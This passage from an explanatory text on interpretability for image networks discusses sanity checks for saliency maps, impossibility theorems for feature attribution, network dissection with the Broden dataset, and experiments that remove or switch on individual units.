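For their other test, Adebayo and colleagues altered the data instead, by shuffling the labels of the training pictures. They trained the same kind of network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of those pictures. It could only do this by memorising them, and on new pictures it did no better than chance. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. A method that gives the same maps for both can't explain how the pictures relate to their labels.

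On handwritten digits, the gradient and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially, and the Grad-CAM maps became more disconnected. The guided back-propagation maps also changed, but still gave positive scores to most of the digit. In the integrated gradients maps, many scores changed sign but the digit stayed recognisable, and Adebayo and colleagues thought an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation. Unlike randomising weights, this test requires a full training run.

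### Objections to the randomisation tests

If a picture contains only a digit on a black background, any sensible saliency map would highlight the digit. A map from a random network might do the same, since random filters also respond to the strokes. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that comparing maps from trained and random networks on such pictures therefore reveals little about the saliency method. They built tasks in which a trained network should respond to different parts of the image than a random network does. For one task, they joined two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, only one of which determined the label. Guided back-propagation highlighted only the espresso after training, but highlighted both photographs when the network was random.

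Yona and Greenfeld conclude that guided back-propagation and the plain gradient both pass the test, and that the test may be too weak to show which is better. Their evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, but it shows that guided back-propagation sometimes depends on training. Nie and colleagues' account allows for this, because the trained convolutional layers determine which patches get through. Guided back-propagation is still a poor method for finding out why a network predicted one class rather than another.

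The similarity measure can also mislead. For two patches A and B, the SSIM is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] × [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is the average of a patch, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance between the patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If a method returned random noise, σ_AB would be about zero, the second factor would be tiny, and the method would appear highly sensitive to the weights. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that noisy gradient maps benefit from this.

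They also argue that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when layers are randomised from the top, because the lower layers stay intact and the positions with large activations there will probably still dominate the output. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size. If random weights give the active group a positive total, their theorem implies that the other group's total matches it only about 3% of the time. In ResNet-34, which has skip connections that carry activations past a layer unchanged, the class scores before and after randomising a layer were still significantly correlated, so a faithful map should also stay similar.

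Binder and colleagues then compared the methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs by replacing the 30 highest-ranked regions with blurred copies and recording the drop in the network's prediction. Guided back-propagation did substantially better than the plain gradient or integrated gradients, the reverse of the randomisation result. This may be because guided back-propagation favours edges, which blurring destroys. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that altering the images in other ways would give different measurements. They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test and not ranking the methods that pass.

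A small adjustment can also make a saliency method pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes one that compares the gradients for all the classes and sets some pixels to zero. With this adjustment, multiplying the input by the gradient passes, and so does layer-wise relevance propagation, the basis of AttnLRP.

### Removing pixels and retraining

If a map ranks the pixels correctly, removing the top-ranked ones should reduce the network's accuracy most. But, as with occlusion, the network may fail because the altered images are unlike those it was trained on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet images with the average colour, which cut a ResNet-50 network's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on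 images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop was due to the unfamiliar images and not to missing information.

Their method, remove-and-retrain, therefore trains a new network each time:

1. Make a map for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a network from scratch on the altered images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Repeat this five times.
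4. Compare the drop in accuracy with the drop after removing random pixels, or pixels chosen by an edge detector.

Across three image datasets, the plain gradient, guided back-propagation and integrated gradients did no better than random removal. Ordinary SmoothGrad did worse than a single map. Only two variants of SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, clearly beat random removal. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the noisy maps before averaging them, and VarGrad uses their variance.

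These results reflect the information in the images more than how the original network used it. Hooker and colleagues illustrated their method on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which were related to the label. They removed the 12 unrelated features first, which is the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but with retraining it held steady until all 12 were gone.

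But the first result is not simply an error. All 16 features contained a shared source of noise, and the original model, a least-squares fit, would have used the 12 to subtract that noise from the other four. It did rely on the 12, but the retrained model cancelled the noise another way, so a map that correctly showed the original model's behaviour would have scored badly.

Remove-and-retrain also favours smooth maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a version of the test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. When integrated gradients or guided back-propagation chose the pixels to remove, accuracy didn't fall until 70% of them were gone. Grad-CAM did much better, and smoothing the maps from the paper's own method improved its result to about Grad-CAM's level. This is probably because a new network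 can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours but can't fill in a solid block. The 2026 workshop version of *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) describes this bias towards blurry maps as persistent and also finds it in a related benchmark, ROAD.

Retraining also takes a lot of computation, and some recent work avoids it. Jeanneret and colleagues combine deletion with insertion, which starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked regions first. Because some networks are generally more confident than others, they rescale each network's results between its own highest and lowest probability. This makes scores from different networks easier to compare, but the networks are still tested on unfamiliar images.

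### Planting a feature whose importance is known

Researchers rarely know which pixels a network uses, but they can build a dataset in which only one feature predicts the label. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did this with photographs of birds that are hard to tell apart. They assigned the labels at random, so the birds' appearance could not predict them. Then they altered only the images labelled positive, for example with a watermark, a blur or a change of hue. Any network that does much better than 50% on new images must be using the alteration.

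A test that adds a clue to the training images must also ensure that the network relies on it. An earlier study had paired dogs and birds with distinctive backgrounds and treated the background as what a correct map should highlight. Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on those images could do well using the animal alone, so a map that ignored the background might have been right.

They scored each map by the share of its total that fell on the region F where the alteration could appear:

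share = Σ_{i in F} |s_i| / Σ_{all i} |s_i|

where s_i is the score of pixel i. The region must include every place where an alteration could have been, because a missing watermark is evidence too. If positive images have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network can correctly reach a negative answer by checking only the top.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks, and 70 of them reached an accuracy above 95%. For these networks, the saliency maps should have placed close to 100% of their total score in the region. The best method, SHAP, placed 69% there on average when the region covered 40% of the image. A map of random scores would have placed 40% there. The methods were often better at showing the presence of a watermark than its absence, so a map for a negative answer can fail to show the real reason for that answer.

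The share should also have risen during training, as the networks became more accurate and thus more dependent on the alteration. It rose consistently for SHAP with watermarks, but the trend was weak or noisy for the other combinations. A series of similar maps is therefore poor evidence that a network's reliance on a feature has stayed the same.

Attention weights did badly on a similar test with text. In beer reviews with random labels, the researchers changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The network's accuracy exceeded 97%, but in the first run these words received only 8.6% of the attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the text.

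The planted alterations are simpler than most things a network learns from ordinary photographs, so good results on them wouldn't guarantee good results in other cases. The poor results are harder to dismiss because people use saliency maps for tasks like finding a watermark in medical images.

Whether a map helps people needs separate testing. The crowd workers who judged Grad-CAM named the object that a map highlighted, which tests whether the map is readable and specific to a class, not whether the network used those pixels. The experiment with doctors and nurses is better evidence of practical use, but it is a single case without a comparison group. In a more direct study, participants would predict the network's answers on new images, and only half of the participants would see the maps.

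### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit that better engineering can't remove for methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, the method treats each feature separately.

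An example with one input shows the difficulty. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 2 and two functions:

f(x) = x/2
g(x) = x − 2·max(0, x − 1.5)

Both f and g are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so every complete method gives x a contribution of 1 for each function. But at x = 2, f is rising and g is falling. A user can't tell from the contribution whether to raise or lower x to increase the output, but can tell from the gradients, which are ½ for f and −1 for g. With more features, linearity allows the same construction for each feature in turn.

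The general theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its current value, and that some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of models is rich enough to combine a given behaviour near the input with many different behaviours further away. ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

Under these conditions, no rule for reading the contributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing at determining whether raising a feature raises the output, or whether the output responds to the feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues mention a clinical-trial study that took contributions near zero to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on patient survival. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow from the contributions alone.

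The guarantee concerns the worst case over all models in the class, so the maps may still be informative about a particular network. The result does not apply to linear models, and the gradient remains reliable for very small changes to the input. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in tests on eight datasets. They propose instead deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times on inputs altered to answer that question.

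Other theorems concern correlated features, which are common in images because neighbouring pixels are usually similar. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that standard attribution can fail for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes scoring groups of features instead. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers rankings across several models. If two equally accurate models rely on a pair of correlated features in opposite orders, a ranking that follows each model must change between them, and a fixed ranking must be wrong about one. Leaving the pair unranked is the only way to avoid both problems. The proof has been checked by computer, but that doesn't establish how often real networks disagree in this way.

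### Choosing a test

The tests measure different things, and a method can pass one and fail another:

| Test | What a pass supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomising weights | The map changes when the weights change | Whether it highlights the right pixels; noise can pass |
| Shuffling labels | The map reflects something about how images relate to labels | Whether it is right for a particular image |
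| Remove-and-retrain | The top pixels contain information that others can't easily replace | Whether the original network used them |
| Planted feature | The method can find that kind of feature in that kind of network | Whether it finds subtler or unplanned features |

Randomising weights is a good first test because it takes little compute and can quickly rule out a method. For a particular application, Zhou and colleagues recommend trying the method on a test network before analysing the real one. For example, someone worried that a network could infer the diagnosis from a scanner's label in the image could train a network that has to use such a label, then check that the method highlights it. Covering or changing the label in the real images then directly tests whether the real network depends on it.

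## Labelling units with concepts by network dissection

Network dissection is a method for finding the word that best describes what activates one unit across tens of thousands of photographs, whereas a saliency map explains one output for one photograph. Bau and colleagues treat each unit as a program for outlining one kind of thing, such as lamps, and score how well its outlines match the ones people have drawn.

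### The labelled images

The method needs images whose pixels already have labels. Bau and colleagues merged five existing collections into the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset, or Broden, which has 1,197 concepts in six categories:

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept | What a label covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 | The whole image |
| Object | 584 | 491 | A region |
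| Part | 234 | 854 | A region |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 | A region |
| Texture | 47 | 140 | The whole image |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 | Single pixels, named by software |

The six counts add up to 1,376, probably because some words belong to more than one category. A pixel can also have several labels. For example, a pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in the original collection is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black" in Broden. Bau and colleagues merged synonyms, ignored words for position, left out 29 very general terms such as "machine", and kept only labels with at least 10 images.

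### From activation maps to a label

The procedure has seven steps:

1. Run every Broden image x through the trained network and save the activation map A_k(x) of each unit k.
2. For each unit, collect its activations at all positions in all images, and find the threshold T_k that only 0.5% of them exceed: P(a_k > T_k) = 0.005.
3. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring positions with evenly changing values.
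4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches T_k. These form the unit's mask, M_k(x).
5. Compare the masks with the pixels L_c(x) that have the label c, adding up the areas over the images before dividing:

   IoU_k,c = Σ |M_k(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M_k(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

6. Give the unit the label with the highest IoU. If that IoU is above 0.04, the unit is a detector for the concept.
7. Count the different concepts that have a detector in the layer. Bau and colleagues call this the number of unique detectors, so ten lamp detectors add one to it.

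Each unit has its own threshold because some units have much larger activations than others. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer (conv5), a map has 169 positions, so an average of 0.85 positions exceed the threshold in each image. A unit that responds to something rare has an empty mask for most images and a large patch in a few.

Suppose two neighbouring positions have activations of 2 and 6 and the threshold is 5. After enlargement, the edge of the mask falls three-quarters of the way from the first position to the second. This edge is less precise than it looks, because AlexNet takes images 227 pixels wide and the conv5 map has only 13 columns, so neighbouring activations are about 17 pixels apart.

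The sums in step 5 include only images with at least one label from the concept's category. Otherwise, a dog detector's score would fall when it correctly activated on a dog in a texture photograph, because those photographs have no object labels.

CSAILVision's *NetDissect Lite*, a simplified version of the MIT group's code, runs network dissection in PyTorch and requires a download of about 1 GB. It enlarges the maps by a faster method, so its results differ slightly from the published ones.

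### What an IoU of 0.04 means

Suppose a unit fires on 300 pixels and a concept covers 900, with 100 pixels in common. Together they cover 300 + 900 − 100 = 1,100 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 100/1,100, or about 0.09. If the unit also fires on 400 pixels of another image that doesn't contain the concept, the IoU falls to 100/1,500, or about 0.07.

A unit that fires on 100 pixels, all inside a concept that covers 1,100, also has an IoU of 0.09. Two-thirds of the first unit's mask lies outside the concept, while the second unit's mask lies entirely inside it but covers little of it. A unit that responds to dogs and sofas can therefore have the same score as one that responds to dogs' noses, so it helps to look at the masks as well.

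The cut-off of 0.04 is low. A unit and a concept that cover equal areas reach it when they share only 7.7% of those areas, because 0.077/(2 − 0.077) = 0.04. Even the highest IoU among the sample units that Bau and colleagues show is far from 1. It is 0.293, for a train detector in ResNet-152, which would mean a 45% overlap if the areas were equal.

A unit that fired at random on 0.5% of the pixels would have an expected IoU of at most 0.005 with any one concept, so the cut-off of 0.04 is at least eight times the chance level. But dissection keeps the best match from 1,197 concepts, some of which have few images, and this makes a high score by chance more likely. Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*, object that the scores are often small and come without a significance test, so a reader can't tell whether a label arose by chance.

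The threshold in step 2 also limits which concepts a unit can be labelled with. If a unit fires on exactly 0.5% of the pixels that count towards the score, its IoU with a concept can't be higher than 0.5% divided by the concept's share of those pixels, even if the unit fires only inside the concept. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels therefore can't reach 0.04. The 0.5% figure is only approximate, since enlarging the maps changes it a little, and leaving out images without the right category of label can change it a lot.

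Colours come close to this limit. Every pixel has one of 11 colour names, so an average colour covers about 9% of the pixels and can reach an IoU of at most 0.055. A rarer colour can reach a higher IoU. Bau and colleagues report a "red" unit with an IoU of 0.100, which is possible under the same assumption only if red covers no more than 5% of the pixels.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, an extended version of the original paper, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) varied the threshold so that between 0.25% and 4% of positions passed. With a looser threshold, more units got labels for colours, textures and large regions. One unit that responded most strongly to paintings and another that responded most strongly to horses both got the label "brown". With a threshold tighter than 0.5%, the method found fewer objects. A label from network dissection therefore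 describes a unit's strongest responses, and the same unit may respond more weakly to something much broader.

The IoU cut-off matters less for comparing networks than for counting their detectors. Bau and colleagues found that changing it altered the number of detectors in every network but did not change how the networks ranked by that number.

### Comparing the labels with human descriptions

To check the labels, Bau and colleagues used an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of scene photographs. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had collected short human descriptions of its units for their 2014 study of object detectors. Crowd workers saw 15 images for each unit, with the most active regions highlighted, and judged whether a phrase described most of the highlighted regions. They did not know whether the phrase came from a person or from network dissection.

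| Layer | Units with a valid human description | Human phrases judged descriptive | Dissection labels judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages leave out units that people couldn't describe. In conv5, 71% of 194 is about 138 units, or 54% of the whole layer.

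Bau and colleagues attribute the poor result in conv1 to Broden having too few words for simple colours and patterns. In conv5, the dissection labels did worst on the 23 units that people had described as textures, where the workers accepted 39% of the dissection labels and 96% of the human ones. For the 114 object units, the figures were 75% and 90%. For the 21 scene units, the workers accepted slightly more of the dissection labels (86%) than of the human ones (81%).

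Some disagreements between the labels and people's descriptions are easy to understand. Dissection labelled one unit "crosswalk" where people had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where they had written "windows". In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, it gave the label "sky" to a first-layer unit that people had described as "blue".

Unlike IoU, the workers' test doesn't penalise labels that are too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that asking people about a unit's top images measures only how often the concept is present when the unit is active. They imagine a unit that fires on dogs and cats, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Both "animal" and "pet" fit every picture that activates the unit, so both would get full marks from the workers. But "pet" has an IoU of 1, while "animal" has an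 IoU of only 3/6 because the unit doesn't fire on three of the animals. Some labels in the accepted 71% may therefore be too broad.

Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 ways of scoring a label. In one, they removed half of the correct concept labels at random. In the other, they added random labels until there were twice as many. Each time, they checked whether the score fell. The IoU was one of five scores that passed both tests. On units from real networks, it fell in 94% of cases when labels were removed and in nearly 100% when labels were added. The score that corresponds to showing people the top images never fell when labels were added.

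It did worse than correlation, another of the five, at finding the right label for units whose concept was already known. Correlation uses the full range of activations. Oikarinen and colleagues think that turning activations into a yes-or-no mask loses useful information, and that no single threshold suits every unit.

Bykov and colleagues also tested network dissection on the output units of trained networks, where the correct labels are known. It labelled about 95% of these units correctly in two networks that outline objects, but only about 19% in three ImageNet classifiers. The ImageNet test suits the method badly because a classifier's output unit gives a single number for the whole image, and because the team had to make the label masks from bounding boxes.

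The 0.5% threshold may have made the labels less accurate. The test used 20,000 images from 1,000 classes, or about 20 per class, but the threshold lets through about 100 images. An output unit for one breed of dog could therefore cover every photograph of that breed and of four similar ones, and the label would go to the breed with the largest boxes. The 19% result is a reason not to use dissection on such units with its standard settings, but it doesn't show that labels for convolutional units are equally unreliable.

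### Rotating a layer

Even an accurate label might not mean that the unit itself is special. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported that individual units were no easier to interpret than random combinations of units. If that is right, a network's representation of lamps is spread through the layer in a way that lets almost any combination of units match some concept, so labelling the units one by one would be arbitrary.

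Bau and colleagues tested this by replacing the 256 units of conv5 with 256 random mixtures of them. They chose the mixtures so that together they form a rotation, which keeps all the information. With two units, whose activations are a and b, a rotation by 45° gives

r1 = (a + b)/√2
r2 = (a − b)/√2

Suppose unit a responds to lamps and unit b to beds. A lamp with a = 4 and b = 0 gives r1 = 2.8 and r2 = 2.8, while a bed with a = 0 and b = 4 gives r1 = 2.8 and r2 = −2.8. Since r1 is the same for both, it can't be used alone to distinguish lamps from beds, but the original activations are easy to recover from r1 and r2 together, since a = (r1 + r2)/√2. r2 would still be a fair lamp detector, so mixing two units doesn't have to destroy every label. In the real experiment, each new unit mixes all 256 old ones.

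If f(x) is the layer's output, Q the rotation and g the rest of the network, then

g(f(x)) = g(Qᵀ(Q f(x)))

A network that first undoes the rotation produces exactly the same outputs as before, so the rotated layer is just as good for telling scenes apart, but it had 80% fewer unique detectors. With partial rotations, the number of detectors fell as the layer was rotated further.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation 10 times on two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number of detectors fell sharply in both. They also checked that a network can learn from rotated activations. They froze the convolutional layers of a scene classifier with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the layers above. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without a rotation and to 51.7% with one.

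This is good evidence against Szegedy and colleagues' claim, at least for these networks and these concepts. If all directions were alike, a rotation would change which concepts had detectors but not how many. The extended paper also suggests that the earlier conclusion could have arisen because a few top images can make a mixture look better than it is. One random mixture looked like a consistent head detector in its top images, but its IoU over the whole data set was lower than that of the best single unit.

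The experiment establishes that rotation changes the number of detectors without changing accuracy, so the two measures don't have to change together. It doesn't show that single units are the best place to look for concepts, because it compares them only with random mixtures of units. A mixture chosen to match "lamp" might do better than any one unit.

### Layers, architectures and training tasks

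In AlexNet, colours and textures dominate the first two layers, and more object and part detectors appear in conv5. Human descriptions of the units in the scene network follow the same pattern. People named a colour for 36 of the 57 units they could describe in conv1 and an object for 2. In conv5, they named a colour for 12 of 194 and an object for 114. Zhou, Bau and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet.

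They ranked architectures by the number of unique detectors in the last convolutional layer. ResNet had the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Deeper networks therefore seem to have more interpretable units, but they often have wider layers as well. Zhou, Bau and Torralba, in *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, give counts for object detectors alone:

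| Network | Training images | Units in the layer | Object detectors | Different objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | ImageNet | 256 | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet | Places | 256 | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet | ImageNet | 2,048 | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet | Places | 2,048 | 774 | 84 |

ResNet has eight times as many units as AlexNet but, on Places, detects only about twice as many kinds of object. The share of units that detect an object is similar, at 38% for ResNet and 32% for AlexNet. Zhou, Bau and colleagues acknowledge that the plain count of unique detectors may favour large networks. VGG had the most unique detectors relative to the number of units in the layer.

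Width probably doesn't fully explain why ResNet detects more concepts than AlexNet. Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled the number of conv5 units to 768, which produced many more unique detectors at nearly the same accuracy. But widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few further concepts, so an AlexNet as wide as ResNet still detects fewer. Either AlexNet's design can't separate more concepts or recognising scenes doesn't require them.

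The training images affect which concepts a network's units detect. Networks trained on scenes had more unique detectors than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects that a network can use to recognise it. ResNet had more object detectors in total after training on ImageNet, but they covered fewer kinds of object. Dog detectors were the most common in both ImageNet networks. Among the Places networks, water detectors were the most common in AlexNet and aeroplane detectors in ResNet.

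Bau and colleagues also dissected self-supervised networks, which learn from a task that needs no human labels, such as putting the pieces of a picture back in order or adding colour to a grey photograph. These networks, all based on AlexNet or a close variant, had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and none had nearly as many detectors as the networks trained on labelled scenes or objects. The network that added colour had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input images were all grey. One that learned to match pictures with sounds had detectors for cars and heads, which often make a noise.

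Object detectors can also form without human labels for each image. Zhou, Bau and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from scratch to help write captions for photographs, and many object detectors appeared. These comparisons suggest that units come to match the concepts a task requires, although the networks differ in their training images as well as their tasks.

### Batch normalisation and accuracy

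Batch normalisation, a common way to speed up training, rescales each unit's values to a standard average and spread over the current batch of images. When Bau and colleagues added it to every convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet, accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell considerably. Three networks that differed from the original only in their random starting weights had about as many detectors as it did, so variation between training runs probably doesn't explain the drop.

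Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for the layer to rotate during training, with the same effect as their deliberate rotation, but they did not test this. Batch normalisation rescales each unit separately and doesn't mix units by itself. ResNet also uses it and had the most unique detectors, so the AlexNet result can't mean that batch normalisation always makes units uninterpretable.

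They also trained the network without dropout, which switches off random units at each training step. This version had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and its accuracy was 49.2%.

Bau and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the activations of each network's last convolutional layer to recognise 40 human actions. Layers with more unique object detectors usually gave higher accuracy. But the supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate clusters, so much of the correlation may come from the difference between those groups. The highest accuracy came from the ResNet trained on ImageNet, although it had fewer unique object detectors than the ResNet trained on scenes.

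### Concepts and roles the score misses

A unit can't get a label that Broden doesn't contain. Zhou, Bau and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to the corner of a room. A unit's concept can also be narrower than any Broden label. A unit for the wooden legs of stools would match only a small part of the area labelled "chair", so its score might fall below the 0.04 threshold. In both cases the unit counts as uninterpretable, although a person could describe it easily. A low number of detectors can therefore result from gaps in the labels, particularly for images unlike Broden's, such as medical scans.

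The method also tests units one at a time and gives each only one label. In GoogLeNet, one unit responded to both horses and dogs, and another to jets and white ellipsoids, but each counts only towards its top-scoring concept. If several units represent a concept together and none of them matches it alone, the method misses it. The enlarged map can also be off by a few pixels, because a unit may not respond to the exact centre of its part of the image.

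A high IoU also doesn't show that the network uses the unit. To measure how much each labelled unit contributed to a particular answer, Zhou, Bau and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the last convolutional layer and multiplied each unit's total activation by its weight for the chosen class. The classifier labelled one photograph of gardening "cutting vegetables", and one of the largest contributors was a unit for tables, which was responding to the ground.

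This works because a linear classifier adds up the contributions. Bau and colleagues describe interpretable units deeper inside a network as only a hint that networks may not be completely opaque. In *Understanding the role of individual units in a deep neural network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) then switched units on and off to see what changed.

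## Checking a unit's label and its effect on the output

A unit that fires on trees may help the network recognise forests, or it may have almost no influence on the output. It may also be firing on something that usually appears next to trees. Network dissection can't distinguish these cases, so researchers change the unit and observe the effect on the output.

### Removing units from a scene classifier

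Bau, Zhu and colleagues did this with VGG-16, trained to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They first labelled the units by dissection, using concept masks drawn by a segmentation model (a network trained to outline objects, parts and materials) instead of by people. The segmentation model works on any photograph, so they could use the scene network's own validation images and 1,825 concepts. However, its outlines are often wrong, with an average IoU against human outlines of only 23% for objects and 29% for parts. A unit's low score may therefore partly reflect the segmentation model's mistakes.

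In the last convolutional layer, the 512 units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit located aeroplanes, although "aeroplane" was not among the scene labels. Its IoU was only 0.09, but a cut-off on its highest activation separated airliners and warplanes from the other ImageNet classes with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. Balanced accuracy gives both groups equal weight, so random guessing would score 50%. People had labelled the ImageNet photographs, so this check doesn't depend on the segmentation model.

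The researchers then set units to zero for every image, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell one kind of scene from all the others. For each kind of scene, they ranked the units by how much removing each one hurt performance on the training images, and measured the effect of removing groups of units on the validation images. The four most important units for ski resorts had the labels snow, mountain, house and tree.

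| Units removed from the last convolutional layer | Ski resorts against all other scenes (chance 50%) | All 365 scenes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The other scenes follow the same pattern. On average, removing a scene's 20 most important units lowered its accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6%.

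So the network recognises each scene mainly through a few units. The evidence about the labels is weaker, because the researchers chose the units by how much damage removing them did, and looked at the labels afterwards. Snow and mountains make sense for a ski resort, but so would sky, people or fences. A harder test would be to use the labels to predict which scenes the network would recognise less well without a given unit.

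Bau, Zhu and colleagues also altered 1,000 images imperceptibly so that the network misclassified them. The units that changed most were those that mattered most to the original and the new class. When the network was made to classify a ski resort as a bedroom, the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, and units for beds, heads and sofas fired where there were none.

### Switching units on and off in an image generator

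An image generator allows a more direct test. Bau, Zhu and colleagues used one from a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to turn random numbers into realistic pictures. The generator's units activate before the picture exists, so a "tree unit" is part of the calculation that draws trees and can't be detecting them. To dissect the generator, the researchers ran the segmentation model on the finished pictures and compared the resulting outlines with the units' activation maps.

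In a generator of church scenes, researchers set the 20 units with the highest IoU for trees to zero. Over 10,000 pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed the same, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them.

The researchers also forced the 20 units that best matched doors to a high activation at one position. On a building, a door usually appeared, with a size and style that suited its surroundings. This worked best on top of an existing window. In the sky or on a tree, the same activations produced almost no doors.

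This is stronger evidence for the labels than the ski-resort result, because the researchers chose these units by their labels alone. But a label doesn't fully describe a unit's role. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must draw trees too. In a generator of kitchens, a window unit's activation predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture contained a large window, but the generator could also draw large windows while that unit was inactive. Door units have little effect in the sky, so a unit's effect also depends on what the other units are doing.

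### When selective units seem unimportant

Two years earlier, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, had reached a discouraging conclusion about units that respond mainly to one class. They measured this preference with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5, while one that activates only for dogs has a selectivity of 1.

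Morcos and colleagues tested whether networks depend most on their selective units by removing units one at a time from three networks and recording how much the error on test images grew. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in error was only 0.095. In an 11-layer network for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so the selective units tended to matter less. In a ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing selective units increased the error no more than removing others. Morcos and colleagues warned that studying a network through its most selective units could be misleading.

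In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) showed that much of the disagreement comes from averaging over classes. When they removed a unit that responded to beds from an AlexNet trained on scenes, overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 percentage points. Because there are 365 classes, that drop lowers overall accuracy by only 50/365, or 0.14 points.

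In the fifth convolutional layer, removing a single unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10% for more than half of the units, but never lowered overall accuracy by as much as 1%. The worst result among 365 classes will look bad partly by chance, so Zhou, Sun and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units, using the kind of rotation Bau and colleagues had used in network dissection. This did less damage to the worst-hit classes. Removing more selective units did less damage to overall accuracy but more to the worst-hit class, so a unit can matter little to overall accuracy and still matter to a particular class.

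Averaging explains less of the CIFAR-10 result, because a drop of 50 points in one of ten classes would lower overall accuracy by 5 points. Depth matters more, since Morcos and colleagues found that most of the negative correlation came from the early layers, whose units feed all later layers. In the later layers, a unit's selectivity was unrelated to how much accuracy fell when it was removed.

A class is also different from a concept. A unit that detected trees perfectly would have low class selectivity in a scene network because forests, parks and ski resorts all contain trees. Morcos and colleagues acknowledged that they had measured selectivity only for classes and that their result might not extend to other features. Zhou, Sun and colleagues came closer to testing whether concept labels predict a unit's effect on the output. They trained a simple classifier on units from three AlexNets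 to predict which scene's classification would be damaged most by removing a unit, given the unit's IoU scores for all the concepts. The classifier was right for 38.7% of units from two other AlexNets, which is far better than random guessing among 365 scenes but still wrong for most units.

### What removing a unit can miss

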